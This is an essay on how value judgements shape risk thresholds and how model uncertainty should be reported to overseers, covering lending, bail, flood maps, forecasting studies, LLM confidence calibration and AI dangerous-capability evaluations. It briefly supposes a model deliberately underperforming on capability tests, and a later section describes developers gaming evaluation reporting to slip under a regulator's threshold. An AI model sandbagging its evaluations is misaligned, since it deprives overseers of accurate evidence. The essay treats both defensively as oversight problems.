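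Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a batch of polio vaccine has a 99% chance of containing no live virus. A vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys might need to be 95% sure, while a doctor who wants to vaccinate children might need to be 99.99% sure. The vet should use the batch and the doctor shouldn't, so a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" is wrong for one of them. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't help, because the vet would throw away vaccine that was safe enough for monkeys. Jeffrey would give both of them the probability and let each decide. Harrell prefers a chance of rain to a forecast of "rain" for the same reason.

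Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, which also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept such hypotheses either, but he counted the objection among the weightiest against his view and conceded that the difficulties might be fatal to it.

The objection is less damaging than Jeffrey feared. Suppose an analyst thinks a borrower's chance of default is equally likely to be 2% or 10%. For a lender deciding on a single loan, that amounts to a 6% chance, which the analyst can report without accepting either figure. But someone still chose which models to consider and when to stop collecting data. Those choices affect the 6%, and whether it was reasonable to stop depends partly on how much harm a wrong figure could do.

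### Hedging and translating

Douglas, one of Rudner's main modern successors, turned his argument into one about responsibility in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. She argues that everyone has a duty to consider the foreseeable consequences of being wrong, and she sees no reason to exempt scientists. In one example, a finding that dioxins are highly carcinogenic leads to strict rules that close useful businesses, while the opposite finding leaves the public exposed. Reporting the uncertainty doesn't remove the duty, because the scientist must still decide whether her estimate of it is good enough to publish.

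Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, thinks scientists can avoid making value judgements by wording their claims carefully. They can weaken a claim until it is as certain as "coal burns", then leave elected politicians to decide how much risk to take. An adviser might list the possible outcomes of each policy, say which ones she can rule out, and admit what she doesn't know. His example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) guidance for its report writers, which describes six levels of understanding and recommends a kind of statement for each. Betz's motive is democratic, since he doesn't want a handful of experts to set a society's goals by deciding what counts as a fact.

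Hedging can make a claim certain but useless. An analyst could be almost sure that a defendant's chance of rearrest is between 2% and 80%, but a judge would learn very little from that. To offer a range of 20% to 40%, the analyst has to accept some chance of being wrong, and how much is acceptable depends on what the judge will do with the range. Betz is right that hedging reduces the influence of the expert's values, but it eliminates that influence only when the evidence is very good or the claim is very weak.

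Even an adviser with a settled belief may have to translate it into somebody else's categories. Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, argues that this translation also involves a value judgement. On the IPCC's scale, for example, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. A scientist who puts the probability of a damaging rise in sea level between 85% and 95% can write "likely", which is safe but weaker than what she believes, or "very likely", which may overstate it. If politicians will pay for a sea wall only when they read "very likely", she can hardly avoid asking whether a needless wall would be worse than a flood. John (2015), in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, likewise objects that IPCC authors still have to translate their claims.

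Steele's argument is strongest for borderline cases and coarse scales. If the scale allowed "85% to 95%", a scientist with that estimate could report it directly. In *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, Parker describes one advantage of coarse scales. The people who build a climate model make many choices that the evidence doesn't settle, and their priorities may influence some of these. Any such choice will alter an exact probability, but it will rarely move a finding from one category to the next. A probability of 78% can change by ten points in either direction and keep the label "likely". But at 89%, a rise of one point changes the label to "very likely".

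Jeffrey's division of labour therefore works only in some cases. Frank (2017), in *Making Uncertainties Explicit*, argues that it is achievable when the choice of method adds little further uncertainty and people are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate the report. A credit agency with millions of past loans comes close to meeting the first condition, so it can report a 10% chance of default and let the lender choose the cutoff. An AI company judging whether its model could help someone build a weapon is far from meeting it. When its experts write "cannot rule out", they are making the kind of judgement Rudner described, and they should be able to say which mistake they were trying to avoid.

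### Three ways to shift responsibility

When an official justifies a decision by saying "the system said high risk", he shifts responsibility from whoever set the threshold to the model. If the model gives a defendant a 30% chance of rearrest, the threshold setter decides whether that counts as high risk. In bail, a local committee decides what consequence to attach to a defendant's score, and a judge who follows the recommendation can cite it if the defendant commits a crime. Albright explains the behaviour of judges in Kentucky this way. In lending, a loan officer can tell an applicant that Desktop Underwriter found her too risky, although Fannie Mae chose the standard she failed to meet.

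Calling a category "only advice" shifts responsibility from the model's builder to its user. Rating agencies did this by calling their ratings opinions, even while regulators were writing those ratings into law. An AI company that assigns a precautionary level without a probability leaves a health ministry to guess how likely the danger is. The defence is fair if the user is free to disagree and knows enough to do so. A bank with its own risk models can ignore a rating it distrusts, but a fund required to sell after a downgrade can't.

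Telling a flooded homeowner "You were outside the zone and chose not to insure" shifts responsibility from the institution to the person it classified. The flood map showed her that her house was outside the zone, but not that it had a 24% chance of flooding within 30 years. If she had successfully appealed to have her house mapped outside the zone, the choice would look even more like her own. Similarly, a platform that treats every content removal as correct unless the user wins an appeal makes users responsible for finding its mistakes.

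An owner who saw the 24%, could afford the premium and still declined has a much weaker complaint than one who saw only the word "outside". The same institution can therefore be entitled to this defence against one customer but not another.

### Crumple zones and cover

A person who works with an automated system can get the blame for its failures. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by shifting blame to its operator.

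Much of her evidence comes from two accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a light on the control panel showed only that a valve had received the signal to close. The valve was stuck open, and the operators misjudged the state of the reactor. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to take over. In both accidents, the people formally in control had little real chance of understanding what was happening. Public accounts emphasised human error, though official investigators also criticised training and equipment. Two cases can't show how common this pattern is.

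Kentucky's judges seem to have had the opposite experience, since the recommendation protected them. Blame may depend on whether the person followed the machine. Suppose a bail official would be right in 60 of every 100 cases where she overrode a "high risk" label. Nobody would notice the 60 successes, and she alone would have to answer for the 40 failures. If she followed the label every time, she would make 60 mistakes instead of 40, but she could attribute all of them to the tool. An institution that wants its staff to use their judgement has to defend reasonable overrides that go wrong.

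The political scientist Christopher Hood argues that institutions also design their procedures to avoid blame. In *The Blame Game* (2011), he notes that people respond more strongly to losses than to equal gains, so officials often benefit more from avoiding blame than from earning credit. They can manage how a failure looks, give the task to somebody else, or adopt procedures that leave them little discretion for anyone to criticise. A fixed threshold is an example of the last strategy, and so is leaving individuals to look after their own risks, as happens outside the flood zone. Hood's wide-ranging cases, mostly from government, show that officials use these strategies but not how often the strategies work.

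An attempt to shift blame for England's school exam grades mostly failed in 2020. After the pandemic closed exam halls, ministers told the exam regulator to keep the spread of grades similar to that of earlier years. The regulator's model lowered about 39% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed, and the government abandoned the results after days of protest. Then prime minister Boris Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm", although the model had done roughly what ministers had asked for. The head of the regulator resigned, but critics continued to blame the education secretary.

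An official who wants to avoid blame may apply a rule consistently and keep good records, which helps the people she classifies. Avoiding blame becomes harmful when the procedure protects the official and nobody remains responsible for whether the threshold was sensible.

### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks a score for the probability that a customer will repay. A bank refused a loan to an applicant known in court as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a broad outline of its method but, citing trade secrecy, refused to say which factors it used or how it weighted them (Cloisters, *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*).

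Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court rejected the view that the bank made the decision and SCHUFA only helped to prepare it, which would have put SCHUFA outside Article 22.

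The court relied on what happened in practice. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judgment as saying that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* explains that the court also saw a gap in legal protection. The bank couldn't have explained the logic of the score because it didn't know it, and SCHUFA knew the logic but wouldn't have had to explain it. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, Article 22 now works as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected doesn't invoke it. There are exceptions, and the court sent the case back for judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German law provided one.

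The ruling makes a score's producer answer for the effects of a threshold that somebody else set. SCHUFA calculates the probability of repayment, and the bank sets the threshold. If one bank automatically refuses everyone whose chance of repaying is below 90%, and another treats the score as one factor among many, the same score counts as a decision at the first bank but only as preparation for one at the second. SCHUFA might not know how each bank uses the score. "Draws strongly" is also a category without a stated boundary. An auditor could get some idea of how strongly a bank relies on the score by counting how often staff depart from it. If staff approve one in every 1,000 low-scoring applicants, the score effectively determines the outcome, but if they approve 300 in every 1,000, it doesn't.

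A second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), followed in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the credit agency had actually used the data to reach the result. Providing a complex formula wouldn't be enough, but explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the agency claims the information is a trade secret, it has to show it to a regulator or court, which weighs the agency's interests against the customer's.

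An explanation of the score can still leave out the threshold. A customer might learn that two more years at the same address would have raised her score by 30 points, but not whether 30 points would have been enough for the phone company. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from November 2026, covers more of this gap because it puts duties on the lender. A borrower whose assessment involved automated processing can ask the lender to explain the assessment and to have a person review the decision.

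In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could rely on the exception for automated decisions needed for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. That would make automated refusals easier to justify, though the right to an explanation would remain.

### Passing the buck with a probability

Reporting only a probability can also be a way to avoid responsibility. In *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets*, Frisch (2020) objects to the hedging defence by appealing to what he calls the no-passing-the-buck principle, which says that scientists ought to give their judgement when they can and a public debate needs it.

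Suppose a magistrate has ten minutes for a hearing and a report that gives the defendant a 30% chance of rearrest. To use that number well, she needs to know how much supervision would lower the risk, how it would burden the defendant, and how the county weighs a needless restriction against a preventable crime. The report leaves the decision to her without giving her this information. If she decides badly, the modeller can truthfully say that three in ten such defendants are arrested again.

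The loan specialists decided better with a yes-or-no signal than with the full probability, which is some evidence that this problem is real, though the signal helped only when its threshold suited the task. Besides reporting probabilities, scientists help choose which actions and outcomes a government considers, as a speaker at the AAP 2026 philosophy conference pointed out. An adviser who leaves supervised release off the list of options influences the decision more than one who misjudges the risk by a few points.

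Experts may even publish probabilities they don't fully believe. Parker discusses a set of climate projections whose report told users they could generally rely on the range between the 10% and 90% probability levels, but also acknowledged that the projections left out some significant sources of uncertainty. Parker describes this as offering an estimate without being willing to fully own it. A planner who trusted the range would take a risk the experts already knew about.

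*Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that decision-makers also have a responsibility, as well as a right, to demand that experts disclose uncertainty. A regulator who has the staff and the legal power to ask how a company reached "cannot rule out" but doesn't ask can't put all the blame on the company. The magistrate with ten minutes has neither the staff nor the power to ask, so more of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed her report.

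### What a published threshold settles

A published threshold can help outsiders tell a bad model from a risky policy. Suppose a lender announces that it approves only people whose predicted chance of default is below 10%, and approves 1,000. If the model is right, fewer than 100 should default on average. Eighty defaults would be within what the threshold setter accepted in advance. If 150 people default, chance is a very unlikely explanation, so either the model was wrong or conditions changed and nobody updated it. If the lender had kept its threshold secret, an outsider couldn't have told whether the 150 defaults came from a faulty model or a deliberate choice to lend to riskier people.

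This check works only if the threshold comes with a probability. Fannie Mae's old minimum credit score of 620 and the "high risk" bands used in bail decisions did not come with one.

People also need to know who chose the threshold and why. FEMA's 1% line is public and has a clear meaning, but it doesn't tell an owner who weighed an unnecessary premium against an uninsured flood. A published reason would give critics something specific to dispute. If a county wrote that it considers a missed violent arrest nine times as bad as a needless restriction, residents could argue that the ratio should be five or 20. Old versions also have to stay public, or whoever sets the threshold can change it after a bad result and appear to have met it all along.

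Publishing the exact threshold isn't always sensible. If a platform announced that it removes posts scoring 0.80 or higher, spammers could rewrite their posts to score 0.79. The platform could instead give the threshold to a regulator in confidence and publish the resulting error rates, which would make it answerable to somebody without helping people evade the rule.

A single public threshold can also be unfair when there is less evidence about some groups than others. Elabbar, writing about the IPCC's assessment of climate impacts, argues on grounds of justice that the standard of evidence should vary in such cases. If one country has 200 studies of its coastline and a poorer one has ten, the same damage may count as well established only in the first. Whoever lowers the standard for the second country should disclose that doing so will lead to more false alarms there.

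Publishing the threshold can also make it easier to blame the person classified, because the institution can say that she could have looked it up. That is reasonable only if she could also look up her own score. An owner who knows that the threshold is 1% but not that her house's score is 0.9% cannot tell how close she is to it.

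## How to report a model's uncertainty to its overseers

An overseer needs more than a score and a threshold, because she has to judge whether the scores are right and the threshold makes sense. But every extra figure takes time to read, so it helps to know how much information a coarse report leaves out.

### What rounding costs

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) measured the accuracy lost by rounding forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency. From 2011 to 2015, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 percentage forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date. The researchers rounded each percentage to the midpoint of a band, as if the forecaster had used a word instead of a number, and compared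 the Brier scores before and after.

The bands match the ways intelligence analysts already write. "We assess that" implies little more than "probably", so it sorts forecasts into only two bands, likely and unlikely. Low, moderate and high confidence give three bands, and rounding each forecast to the midpoint of its band turns everything from 67% to 100% into 83.3%. Official lists of phrases such as "very unlikely" give seven bands. The table's last four columns show how much this rounding worsened the average Brier score.

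| Forecasters | Brier score before rounding | Seven bands, 2015 official scale | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

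The superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, lost by far the most accuracy. The 562% figure exaggerates their loss because it averages percentage changes in some very small numbers. If a superforecaster gives a 2% chance to something that doesn't happen, her Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding her forecast to 16.7%, the midpoint of the lowest of three bands, raises the score to 0.028, which is about 70 times as high but still good. On the median question, superforecasters' scores got 142% worse with two bands, 55% worse with three and 1.7% worse with the official seven.

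The official scale did better than seven equal bands because its end bands are narrow. It rounds a forecast of 2% to about 3%, while equal bands round it to 7%. But its bands for "likely" and "unlikely" are wider, which made more than half of the forecasts slightly worse. An institution that can use only a few labels should probably use narrow bands for the probabilities at which it makes its highest-stakes decisions.

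Rounding ordinary forecasters' probabilities away from 0 or 100% slightly improved the score on the median question, but made the average score worse. Some of these forecasters were presumably overconfident. But the average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 bands. Education and numeracy barely predicted how many bands a forecaster could use, whereas practice, teamwork and an hour of training in probability were all associated with finer distinctions. An agency could therefore teach its analysts to give useful percentages.

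### How readers understand the words

The rounding test assumes that readers take each phrase to mean the middle of its band, but they often don't. Friedman and colleagues recount that, before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the plan about a 30% chance of success but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

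The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested the climate panel's scale, on which "very likely" means at least 90%. In a 2009 study, volunteers read sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probabilities the authors meant. Their estimates differed from the official meanings even when they had the definitions in front of them. In a larger 2014 study across 24 countries and 17 languages, readers consistently took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Putting the numerical range next to the phrase reduced the error.

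Such a misreading can change a decision. A planner who will build a sea wall if the chance of damage is above 80% should build it when a report calls the damage "very likely", but she won't if she thinks the phrase means about 70%.

Officials may hesitate to publish a range because they expect people to trust them less if they do. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, using figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. The participants were members of the public reading short items, so the result may not apply to a minister under pressure,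 but it suggests that a numerical range reduces trust in an institution less than a vague warning that the figure might be wrong.

Intelligence reports also mix up how likely a judgement is to be true with how well the evidence supports that likelihood. The two can differ, since a fair coin has only a 50% chance of landing heads, yet anyone can be highly confident of that figure. A 2017 US report on Russian interference in the presidential election printed an official list of 14 probability terms, but its key judgements used none of them. They gave levels of confidence instead, so readers had to guess how likely each judgement was to be true. A probability estimate with an interval keeps the two separate, because the estimate gives the chance and the interval's width shows how well the evidence supports it.

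### Confidence labels from language models

A developer might ask an AI model to label its own answers, so that people need to check only the doubtful ones. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested such labels on 24 models. Each model tried to fill gaps in 200 algebraic proofs and rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers chose five levels because the models, like those in Dai and Wang's study, kept repeating a few values when asked for a number between 0 and 1. They then treated the levels as probabilities of 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%.

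| Model | Correct answers | Calibration error at level 5 | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 0.008 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 0.12 | 0.12 |

When GPT-5.2 gave an answer the top confidence label, "5", the answer was right about 95% of the time. A user could reasonably have accepted those answers and checked the rest. The same policy would have been unsafe with most of the other models, whose largest errors were at levels 4 and 5. Three of the weakest models were usually off by 70 to 90 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3 wrongly called more than 150 gaps impossible to fill, with a median confidence of 4. Because the accuracy of answers labeled "5" varies by model, a company that replaces one model with another has to check that accuracy again.

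Even GPT-5.2 was off by 0.5 at one of its other levels. With only 200 answers spread over five levels, an error that large may come from a handful of cases. The errors also depend on the probabilities the researchers chose for the levels. If they had treated level 4 as 60%, an overconfident model would have looked better with the same answers.

A confidence figure can also cover too much text. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) points out that one answer may contain four claims, three of them correct. A confidence of 70% in the whole answer doesn't help a reader find the wrong one. The paper's method splits answers into short claims and rates each separately. With GPT-4o, an older model, it had an expected calibration error of only 0.006 on trivia questions. On questions that invite common misconceptions,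 the error was 0.412, because the model was confident in false claims. A method that cross-examined the model had an error of 0.112 on the same questions.

A risk report that gives only one overall confidence level hides how much certainty varies between its claims. Its writers may be nearly certain about the test results but very unsure whether the tests resemble real misuse, so each claim needs its own estimate.

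### One try or every try

A success rate also depends on what counts as success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants, but all five scored 100% when one success in four was enough.

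Multiplying probabilities accounts for much of the fall. A model with a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, would get four in a row right 89% of the time. The questions were also harder for AI than a random set of easy questions, because each group started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong. The figures therefore overstate how often these models fail at everyday tasks.

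All three scores can be accurate, but they suit different decisions. A hospital that wants software to read medicine labels needs the score for getting every attempt right. An overseer worried about cyberattacks needs the score for succeeding at least once, since an attacker can keep trying. If a report gives only "97%", she has to guess which score it is.

### Forty-four successes in 100 runs

Suppose a company treats a model as dangerous if it can complete a certain kind of hacking task at least half the time. Testers draw 100 different tasks at random and run the model once on each. It succeeds on 44, so the company reports that the model is "below threshold".

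The observed rate is indeed below 50%, but the model's true rate, its average over all such tasks, could be higher. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit the result:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

Here p is 0.44, n is 100, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The range is about 35% to 54%, which includes the threshold.

An overseer may also want the chance that the true rate is above 50%. Calculating it requires an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test. If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely (a uniform prior), then after 44 successes and 56 failures the true rate has a beta distribution with parameters 45 and 57, and the chance that it is above 50% is about 12%. If the previous model had scored 48%, the overseer would have reason to start with a higher expectation, and the resulting chance would be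 higher.

Whether a 12% chance that a model is dangerous matters depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If missing a dangerous model is eight times as bad as putting needless safeguards on a harmless one, safeguards are justified whenever the chance exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. At 12%, leaving them off would be a mistake, even though the label "below threshold" would be accurate.

These figures assume 100 independent results. Testers often run a few tasks many times instead, and a model that succeeds at a task once will probably succeed at it again. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ measures how alike the results for one task are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The table shows the results, with 44 successes in each case.

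| Tasks and runs | ρ | Equivalent independent runs | 95% interval | Chance that the true rate exceeds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, once each | – | 100 | 35% to 54% | 12% |
| 20 tasks, 5 times each | 0.3 | 45 | 31% to 58% | 21% |
| 10 tasks, 10 times each | 0.3 | 27 | 27% to 62% | 27% |
| 10 tasks, 10 times each | 0.6 | 16 | 23% to 67% | 32% |

When there are ten tasks and the results are closely related, the chance that the model is above the threshold is almost three times what the simple calculation gives. Running the same ten tasks another 1,000 times would hardly help, because the overseer wants to know about tasks that nobody has tested. Friedman and colleagues faced the same problem because many of their 888,328 forecasts concerned the same question, so they based their significance tests on 380 questions.

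*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Evan Miller, Anthropic, 2024) found that accounting for related questions could more than triple the standard error on popular tests. If the standard error triples, 100 questions carry about as much information as 11 independent ones.

Intervals of this kind don't cover mistakes that affect every run. If the testers gave the model poor tools, or the model deliberately underperformed, its true ability could be far above 54%. The result also applies to single attempts. A model with a 44% chance of success on each attempt has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts.

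### Seven things to report

The failures in flood mapping, lending, ratings, bail, moderation and AI safety suggest what an overseer should ask for. Each item in the table would have exposed at least one of these failures.

| Item | What it exposes | What it can't expose |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate and interval for a clearly defined event | A category that chance alone could explain | Errors common to every test |
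| Threshold, who set it, and the assumed cost of each error | A policy choice that looks like a finding | Whether those costs are right |
| Share of cases near the line | How many categories a small error could reverse | Which of those cases are wrong |
| Observed frequency in each band and in narrower bands | Errors that cancel within a wide band | Errors where cases are few, or where the decision changed the outcome |
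| Evidence needed to enter and to leave the category | Hidden hysteresis | Whether anyone follows the rule |
| Date of the last check and of the data behind it | Category persistence | Whether the check was any good |
| Who may override the category, and how often they do | Staff who always follow the label, or never do | What would have happened under the other decision |

Defining the event that a probability refers to takes care. Cen, Siderius and colleagues list five possible meanings of "a 20 percent chance of rain" in *Making Sense of AI Risk Scores*, including rain for a fifth of the day, rain on a fifth of similar days, and certain rain over only a fifth of the city. A "30% risk" on a bail score could likewise refer to any arrest or only to a violent one, and to the period before trial or the next two years.

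"Near the line" should mean within the score's margin of error. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 10%, and the estimates are typically off by two percentage points. If 300 of its 1,000 applicants score between 8% and 12%, a slightly different model might reverse many of those decisions. If only ten score in that range, the exact position of the line hardly matters. FEMA could similarly count the houses within a foot of the calculated flood level.

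The report should give observed frequencies as counts as well as percentages, because a reader can work out the uncertainty from "38 of 100" but not from "38%" alone. It should also use narrow bands, since a single band from 0.2 to 0.4 can look perfectly calibrated even when the scores within it are reversed, with higher scores going to less likely events. A calibration measure that doesn't use bands can supplement them but not replace them, because it usually doesn't show where on the scale the errors are.

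The entry and exit rules matter most for credit ratings and AI safety levels, because neither rating agencies nor AI companies have published their criteria for leaving a category. The record of overrides would help determine, for example, how strongly a bank relies on a SCHUFA score.

For the hacking model, the whole report could fit in a paragraph:

> Safeguards are on. The model completed 44 of 100 tasks, with one run each, in November 2026 (95% interval 35% to 54%). The safety board set the threshold at 50% in March. It treats a missed capability as eight times as bad as needless safeguards, so safeguards apply when the chance that the model exceeds 50% is above 11%. That chance is now 12%. Safeguards come off only if it falls below 5% in two consecutive tests. Of six earlier models with a chance between 5% and 20%, one later exceeded the threshold. The next test is due in February. Only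 the board can override this result, and it has never done so.

One model in six is far too few to establish calibration, but it gives the overseer a record to add to. The paragraph also puts the treatment first, whereas "below threshold" would have suggested that no action was needed.

### Overload and tailored signals

A magistrate with ten minutes or a moderator with hundreds of posts to review doesn't have time for all seven items, and doesn't need them. The experiment with loan specialists supports giving front-line staff a simple label instead. Somebody still has to check that the label's threshold suits the task, and that person needs the details.

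A developer could go further and adjust the output to correct for each user's habits. Cen and colleagues imagine a tool that learns that a doctor is reluctant to recommend surgery, and so reports a patient's risk as 0.9 when its real estimate is 0.7. The patient may make a better choice, but neither she nor the doctor knows the original estimate. If the doctor reads a new study and changes her practice, the adjustment becomes an error. A tool like this should keep the original estimate where an overseer can see it.

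### False precision

Mark Lowenthal, a former intelligence official, asks in his textbook what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". In the tournament, rounding away differences of about that size made forecasts less accurate, which partly answers his question. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision "can be real", but that coarse scales discard information from the best forecasters.

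The concern may be more justified for the people who produce the numbers than for those who read them. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. But when they made their own estimates, using numbers increased their overconfidence, especially among the less accurate. An agency that starts to require percentages should therefore also track its analysts' accuracy and give them feedback.

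The number of digits in an estimate should suit the width of its interval. "44%, with a range of 35% to 54%" is reasonable, but "43.87%" is more precise than 100 runs can justify.

### Gaming the interval

A developer can exploit a report format once it knows how the overseer will use it. Suppose a regulator treats a model as dangerous only when the whole 95% interval for its success rate is above 50%. That requires at least 531 successes in 1,000 independent runs, or 15 in 20. A model with a true success rate of 65% would almost certainly be classed as dangerous after 1,000 runs but only about 25% of the time after 20, so its developer would benefit from testing less.

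The opposite rule treats a model as safe only when the whole interval is below 50%. At an observed rate of 44%, the developer would need about 270 independent runs to show this, so it has a reason to test more. It could still run several series of tests and publish only the most favorable one. Registering the number of runs in advance and reporting every series would prevent that, but only if someone outside the company can see the logs.

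### Probabilities that nobody can check

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note the argument that every event is unique in some way, and that much depends on which other events one compares it with. This is a reply to critics who say a unique event can't have a probability. A new AI model is unlike any earlier one, but it is also one of dozens of frontier releases and one of thousands of new software products. Each comparison gives a different base rate, so a report should name the comparison it uses.

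Estimates of the risk of very rare disasters are hard to check in practice. If a company puts the chance that a release leads to a catastrophe at one in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the risk is no higher. At five releases a year, that would take 600 years. The tournament can't show whether such estimates are any good, because its forecasts came an average of 76 days before a question closed, and researchers could score all of them.

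A company can divide its risk estimate into parts and say which ones it measured. For example, it might know from measurement that its filters miss two in every 1,000 harmful requests, but only be guessing how many people will attempt an attack. An overseer can check the first figure and ask several experts to estimate the second. If their answers range from ten people to 10,000, the report should give that range, because an average would hide the disagreement. The label "low risk" would also hide that the second figure is a guess.

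### What existing standards ask for

Several published standards already cover parts of this list. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a short document to accompany each model, stating which decision thresholds the developer used and why, and how the developer estimated the uncertainty in the results. Cen and colleagues' proposed specification focuses on what the inputs and outputs mean, where the data came from and how the system turns them into a score. It also requires an alert whenever the tool changes. They argue that a specification would help separate the designer's liability from the user's, which is harder when nobody has written down what a score means.

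STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, is closer to what an overseer of frontier AI needs. Developers who follow it explain what level of performance would be worrying, how they ran the tests and how uncertain the results are. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI have to define levels of acceptable risk, with a safety margin that allows for the limits of their tests. Under that rule, a company would find it hard to defend the hacking model's 44% as safely below 50%. But the code doesn't fix the size of the margin, and companies send their full reports to the EU's AI Office instead of the public.

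These documents contain much less about what happens after the first classification, such as what evidence would lower a model's level or how often managers override the result. They also can't require much reporting of observed frequencies, because frontier developers have so few outcomes to count. Medicine has more outcomes, and TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of clinical prediction models, asks researchers to report calibration as well as how well a model ranks patients. Bail tools, credit models and content classifiers also produce thousands of outcomes a year, so their overseers could ask for the same reporting.
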